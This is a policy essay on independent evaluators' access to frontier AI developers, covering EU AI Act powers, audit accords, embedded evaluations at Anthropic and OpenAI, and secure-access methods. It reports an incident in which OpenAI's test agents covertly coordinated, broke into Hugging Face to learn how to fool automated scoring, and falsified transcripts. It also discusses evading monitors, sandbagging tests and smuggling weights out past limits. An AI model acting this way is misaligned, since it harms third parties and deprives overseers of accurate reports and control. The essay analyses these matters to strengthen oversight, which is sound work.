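The EU has the clearest example of access by right. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission must explain the purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

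Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

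The Commission can then request access to the model through an interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone wouldn't give a tester white-box access, because the code that runs a language model is useless for testing without the weights. Article 92 doesn't name weights, fine-tuning or helpful-only versions, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A developer could still argue that a particular request was inappropriate, perhaps because a copy of the weights outside the company would be too easy to steal, and the EU's courts might have to decide.

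Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their main duties.

#### Does the fine make refusal too expensive?

A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

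0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Suppose the company expected an evaluation to reveal a problem that would keep its model off the market for several months and cost it €1 billion. Even if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine, the fine alone would be too small to make it cooperate.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can use Article 93 to require it to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than €600 million. But the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. An inconclusive test probably wouldn't be enough, so the Commission bears much of the burden of persuasion at that stage, even though it can compel the developer to produce evidence.

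The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Its duties apply mainly to developers that put a model on the EU market, so the Commission's power is much clearer over a model already on sale than over one that only the developer's staff use. An American company could run a new model internally for months, or launch it everywhere except Europe, before the Commission had a strong claim to test it. Article 92 therefore does little about the pre-release risks that METR described.

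#### What the code of practice adds

The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the period before release in more detail. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the code describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

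Developers that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. They can skip the independent testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they made a real effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. Both exceptions are reasonable, but developers would usually be the first to judge whether they apply. A developer that wrongly believed its new model was no more dangerous than the last one could skip the outside test that might have revealed the mistake.

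Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, and the benchmark for testing time is 20 business days. "Appropriate" is vague enough that one developer might offer a chat interface with safety filters on, and another might offer fine-tuning and internal test reports. Both could claim to have followed the code until the Commission told them otherwise.

The code also doesn't give any particular evaluator a right to test. If METR asks for fine-tuning access and the developer prefers another organisation that needs only a chat interface, METR can't appeal. Still, the developer negotiates under different conditions from those in Britain or the United States, because if the outside report has too little detail to show whether the developer has complied with the Act, the Commission can demand more information under Article 91 and then request access itself.

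This makes premise 2 weaker in the EU than elsewhere, at least for released models. A developer can choose its first outside evaluator, but it can't rule out that others will examine the model too.

### Auditors

Lawmakers can also require audits instead of having a government body do the testing. Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for an annual independent audit of frontier developers. Recurring audits work well for examining things that change slowly, such as a company's security, its procedures for deciding whether to release a model, and its record of following its own safety policy. They are less suited to measuring what each new model can do. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, so an auditor who visited each August would have arrived after all three were on sale.

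At the federal level, audits rest on a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
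2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that no one announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving their customers. The commission might still be able to act against a company that falsely advertised its audits, but probably not against one that openly withdrew from the accord.

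#### Who is responsible for safety?

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is weaker than the conclusion of the asymmetry argument, because a company can be responsible for safety without having to prove it. The companies accept something like the cost burden, since they have to arrange the audits. They also accept part of the burden of production, though the evidence goes to their own boards. They accept no burden of persuasion, because nobody outside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough, and no release depends on whether it is.

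Auditors also assess whether a company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model exceeds a capability threshold. The model that broke into 30 of 100 test computers with ordinary tools broke into 60 after fine-tuning, which is above the threshold of 50. But if the company intended to test it only with ordinary tools, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had carried out the test as planned and recorded the score correctly. An auditor could ask to fine-tune the model, and the accord allows companies to hire an evaluator who does this kind of work, but it doesn't require them to.

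Trump justified self-policing partly by saying that the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," as Duball quotes him. This is close to premise 1, that the developer knows more than anyone else, but Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He thought developers should supervise themselves because outsiders know too little to do it, whereas the asymmetry argument is that developers should have to convince outsiders because outsiders know less.

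The two sides disagree mainly about premise 4, whether developers gain from not looking for dangers in their own models. If a company has strong reasons to find those dangers, it makes sense to leave the work to the people who understand the models best. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But if testing is costly and bad results delay profitable releases, a company's knowledge of its models makes it easier to avoid tests it expects to fail. Deeper outside access would also weaken Trump's reason for self-policing, since it would make the models easier for others to get into.

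Some of the signatories expect more rules. Their accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Critics don't think it is enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's risks to Americans would take strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

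#### The first deadlines

The September accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

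The auditors may start work a month before there are standards for them to check. That could be useful if they spend the month learning how the company operates and pointing out gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to find fault with them, and the company will have chosen both the auditor and the standards.

Stan also notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and, without missing a deadline, release several models over the following year before the first audit ends.

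## What does employee-like access add?

Some outside evaluators have already had deeper access to AI companies than the accord's auditors will need. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with employee-like access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper written largely at the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues argue that these evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see (alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intend).

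Someone testing through an interface can query a model and read whatever documents the developer sends. An embedded evaluator can also talk to the people who built the model, read internal reports and logs, use models the company may never release, and examine the live systems that run and monitor them.

Employee-like access also makes it easier to investigate unexpected results. An embedded evaluator who gets a lower score than the developer's own team could ask an engineer which agent software the team used, borrow it, and repeat the test the same day. An outside tester could also ask for the software, but would first have to know it existed.

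Some risks depend on the developer's internal systems as well as on the model. Developers now let AI agents write code and run experiments on company computers with little supervision. Whether this is safe depends on what the agents can reach, whether anything monitors them, and whether someone reads the alerts. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly.

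### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and the monitors could miss bad behaviour in the activity they did cover.

METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Even full white-box access to Claude wouldn't have revealed it, because the flaw wasn't in the model.

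The pilot was small and covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's account doesn't mention checking whether staff dealt with alerts quickly enough to prevent harm. Findings like these also go out of date as the company changes its systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed a real break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by running tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate, and together they broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

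OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A pre-release test would therefore have missed it, regardless of how much time or access the testers had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders usually test the final checkpoint, while this problem arose much earlier in development.

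OpenAI's own statistics wouldn't have given much warning either. The company has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 percent of internal activity, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days on site. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which took no payment from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

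Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder, reporting on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, had said the goal was to steal test solutions. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had the record of their reasoning. The difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the solutions wouldn't have removed the motive to fool the scoring.

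The investigators asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But they couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanation by putting the model in a similar situation and changing one detail at a time. They also had no direct access to the infrastructure data.

About 10 percent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. This cost roughly $400,000, and these agents were often unreliable.

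The investigation focused on one week and left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't set out to confirm its claims.

### A risk report with a private version

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how private information can change a risk assessment near a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A large speedup would be dangerous because new capabilities could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

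METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

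In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But they thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

The public wording may have been true, but many readers would have pictured a comfortable margin below 2, when there was hardly any. A tester with access only to the model couldn't have discovered this, because the figures describe the pace of work inside the company.

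The public still hasn't seen most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers can't check it. METR was at least able to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

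Access didn't settle the question for METR either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

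METR's team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

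On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and also expects to assess OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire will study models' internals to help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

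The other two agreements, with Apollo Research and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, are easiest to compare with Anthropic's. Most of the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
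| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models with visible reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
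| Other publishing terms | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal, because the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was such a model. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in another one, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's independent Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

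Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team dropped a safety test after a bad result. Under its rule about employees, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds its own evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers could then hold the refusal against OpenAI, as the court does with Hay and Spier's missing videotape, although they may not know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

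Both companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, so OpenAI can withdraw by declining to renew them. It intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details.

Before Anthropic's October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic socially. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In its November review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But METR couldn't make Anthropic act on the disagreement, and this lack of power was Gyges's main point.

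### Altman's promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, soon after Amodei did. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the November agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms don't meet that promise. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger.

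NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. That would discourage employees from contacting Apollo about concerns they don't want to raise with management.

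OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

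This is a fair defence of a first pilot. Someone reviewing a set of alignment tests for six weeks may not need to read every internal message. But it doesn't address the complaint about Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. A main benefit of being on site is the chance to come across problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, and narrow access reduces that chance.

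### What evaluators ask for

On 18 September, before either company had announced detailed terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
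3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions, and can speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

OpenAI's program does well on the second condition. Transluce's pilot falls short of the fifth, and the ban on results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the third.

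According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may be useful for safety, but it gives the public less independent assurance than a report written mainly for outsiders.

Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce announced a pilot with much less access. An evaluator that relies on the developer's consent can refuse poor terms, but then it may get no access.

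Charnock and colleagues organise the same choices into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and models' alignment |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access that comparable employees have |
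| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they investigate? | Throughout, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months |
| Who should hear about unresolved problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

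Their rule for handling requests also bears on the burden of proof. The developer should give evaluators any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Under Transluce's agreement, by contrast, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, although Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

Charnock and colleagues also see a danger in leaving this access voluntary. A developer that lets evaluators in may end up with damaging findings on record, which a court may force it to disclose. One court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out, much as the chemical manufacturers Wagner describes had reason not to test their products.

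### Checking the developer's claims

Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders either assess training runs themselves or verify developers' safety claims about them. Under the second option, the developer still has to make its case first, because outsiders can't try to verify or refute a claim until the developer states it. Deep access then gives outsiders a better way to check that case.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is built around four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

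1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it.
2. Strong tests and attacks by red teams don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Evaluators can refute the third claim with a single clear case, but they can't verify it just by finding nothing. An absence of known attempts is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed one, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a model has attempted subversion, and *d* the probability that monitoring would catch an attempt. If monitoring finds nothing, the remaining probability is

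*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Charnock and colleagues cite METR tests in which monitors caught an average of 52 percent of bad behaviour without access to the model's reasoning, and 80 percent with it. If *p* is 10 percent, a clean record lowers it to about 5 percent with the weaker monitoring and about 2 percent with the stronger. The real figures could be much worse if a model was trying to avoid detection. Embedded evaluators are well placed to find out, because they can test the monitors as well as read the alerts.

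Apollo may also be unable to verify or refute a claim, and it has promised to report the questions it couldn't assess. But OpenAI has no duty to hold a model back when Apollo can't verify a claim about it, so the pilot doesn't change who bears the burden of persuasion.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. Access gives evaluators an opportunity to produce evidence, but they still have to choose a good test, run it properly and report enough detail for others to judge the result. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is harder to repeat than a test on a public model. For example, another laboratory can't rerun METR's analysis of private figures that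 Anthropic redacted.

Good evidence may also fail to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of the 1,120 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, then looked for a response to the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk.

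The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company had to credit the outside finding. Governments didn't do much more. They found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding action.

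Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings counted as having no response, because that count would include problems they fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good security reasons to keep a fix vague, but outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing has fixed the problem.

Nearly all of this period also came before embedded evaluation, so nobody knows yet whether companies respond better to evaluators who work inside them. Such evaluators can at least test a fix on the real system instead of taking the company's word. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt and report their progress. That would let outsiders see whether the findings had any effect, although a developer could still reject every recommendation.

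## Can deep access be given securely, and can outsiders make use of it?

A developer that wants to give outside evaluators deep access still has to keep its secrets from leaking. The evaluators need enough skilled staff and computing power to use that access. If they lack either, they probably can't draw out a model's abilities as well as its developer can, whatever access the law or a contract allows.

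### What could leak

The weights are the most valuable secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without safety filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer could never get the copy back. Details of the design and training would help a competitor build a similar model. Evaluators also produce dangerous information, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI staff getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and leaves out the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

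*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of these risks. It was written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google. After consulting 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table shows some of their ratings, and a dash means they gave no rating.

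| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

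A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, regardless of how much damage the attack would do. Access to inputs and outputs rates "high" for bypassing safeguards because people usually bypass them by sending prompts, but any customer can do that. An evaluator testing the public product therefore adds little risk. A helpful-only model is more sensitive, because a criminal who stole an evaluator's password would have no refusals to get past.

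Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety features. This risk seems less worrying in a capability test, where the evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy and the developer can delete it afterwards. Reading internals is harder to make safe, because an evaluator may want to read the weights.

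These ratings are expert judgments, and some of the threats are hypothetical. They also cover only private evaluators, so they may not apply to a government body with secure buildings and vetted staff. But models do leak through outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

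### Access without a copy

A developer can avoid Meta's mistake of handing out copies by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators send in their analysis code. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this "de facto white-box" access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, because evaluators can run any analysis but can't copy the weights.

A dishonest evaluator could still try to smuggle the weights out among the results, so the developer would limit how much data can leave. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so with a limit of one gigabyte a day, the theft would take 1,000 days.

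The same limit restricts honest work. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token, one token produces two megabytes and a 1,000-token transcript produces two gigabytes. An evaluator could export one transcript's activations every two days, far too slow for training a probe. The evaluator would have to train the probe on the developer's servers and export only its scores.

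Developers have used some safeguards on frontier models, while others are still prototypes.

| Safeguard | How it protects the developer | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the developer's servers | The weights never leave | Common for black-box tests, with fine-tuning in some cases |
| On-site work | The developer controls the computers and what leaves the building | METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 |
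| Secure enclave | Hardware hides the model from the people testing it | Prototype |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computers process the data while it stays encrypted | Far from ready for large language models |

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site testing but called it "currently unfeasible" in March 2025. They thought governments might see foreign inspectors as spies, and no international body exists to send neutral ones. METR has since shown that on-site work is possible when a company invites it. But METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, so METR's work doesn't show whether a developer would accept inspectors from a foreign government.

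A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's operator can't look into. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect a model, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes an early demonstration that could only run benchmarks and that revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

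Much of the remaining protection is ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, physical security keys, session logs and security checks on evaluators, none of which requires new technology.

### Hiding the test questions

Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict using sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

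*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Training data often falls into the first overlap, because evaluators need it to interpret their results and developers want to keep it private. Test questions can fall into the second, because a developer may want to watch the evaluators to check that they stay within agreed limits, and it would then see the questions even if it may not care about them.

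If questions from a test for dangerous abilities get into the training data, a later model may look more dangerous than it is, which no developer wants. The bigger worry is that a developer could train its model to fail those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used signs such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official test, and ran the emission controls differently the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Bucknall and colleagues give no example of a developer cheating this way, but outsiders would find such cheating hard to detect.

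The safeguards in common use make this problem worse, because the developer's computers process every question. Some developers promise customers "zero data retention", meaning that they won't store what customers send, but evaluators may have no way to check this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions. A neutral intermediary could run the test and keep both sides' secrets, but the developer would have to give up some control over its model.

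Evaluators who keep their methods secret also make it harder for the developer to help them. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and better information, though they might have to rediscover things the developer already knew. Access and information could probably replace the developer's help with anything recorded in its documents, but less so with tricks that its engineers have never written down.

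As a compromise, the evaluator could share its methods and some practice tasks but withhold the final questions. The developer's engineers could help fix the agent software on the practice tasks before the evaluator ran the real test alone. Since the developer's servers would still process the final questions, a cautious evaluator would use new ones for the next model.

### Staff and budgets

UK AISI is the best-equipped government tester. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) a year. It recruits from AI companies, but The New York Times reports that pay below senior level is capped at £145,000 and that many staff turned down offers worth millions of dollars.

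CAISI has far less money and staff than UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits the higher figure, and more than three times its staff. That staff ratio would probably mean CAISI has a few dozen people.

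CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. The White House removed one director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its assessments. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which could deprive a small organisation of much of its experience.

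A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, including high-security computing facilities.

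The EU AI Office has more people but also more duties. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Forkast says later hiring brought the total to about 165, many of whom do legal or administrative work. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI alone.

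METR has to divide its staff between its ordinary tests and its embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The cost of strong elicitation

These budgets look small compared with the cost of a serious attempt to draw out a model's abilities. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. Spending that much on one model would take a tenth of CAISI's $10 million budget, but only about 1 percent of UK AISI's.

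Retries alone can be expensive. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 hacking puzzles with the 367 attempts per puzzle that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss, and each attempt costs $10. The total would be

100 × 367 × $10 = $367,000

UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate models' hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Even with excellent access, an evaluator that can afford only ten attempts per puzzle may wrongly conclude that a model can't solve it.

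UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of government computing, which helps it study models with downloadable weights and build its own tools. But if a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, evaluators have to run and fine-tune the model there, and the developer decides how much computing they get. A government could pay for that computing, but it would still need the developer to make the chips available.

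### Can AI agents do the work?

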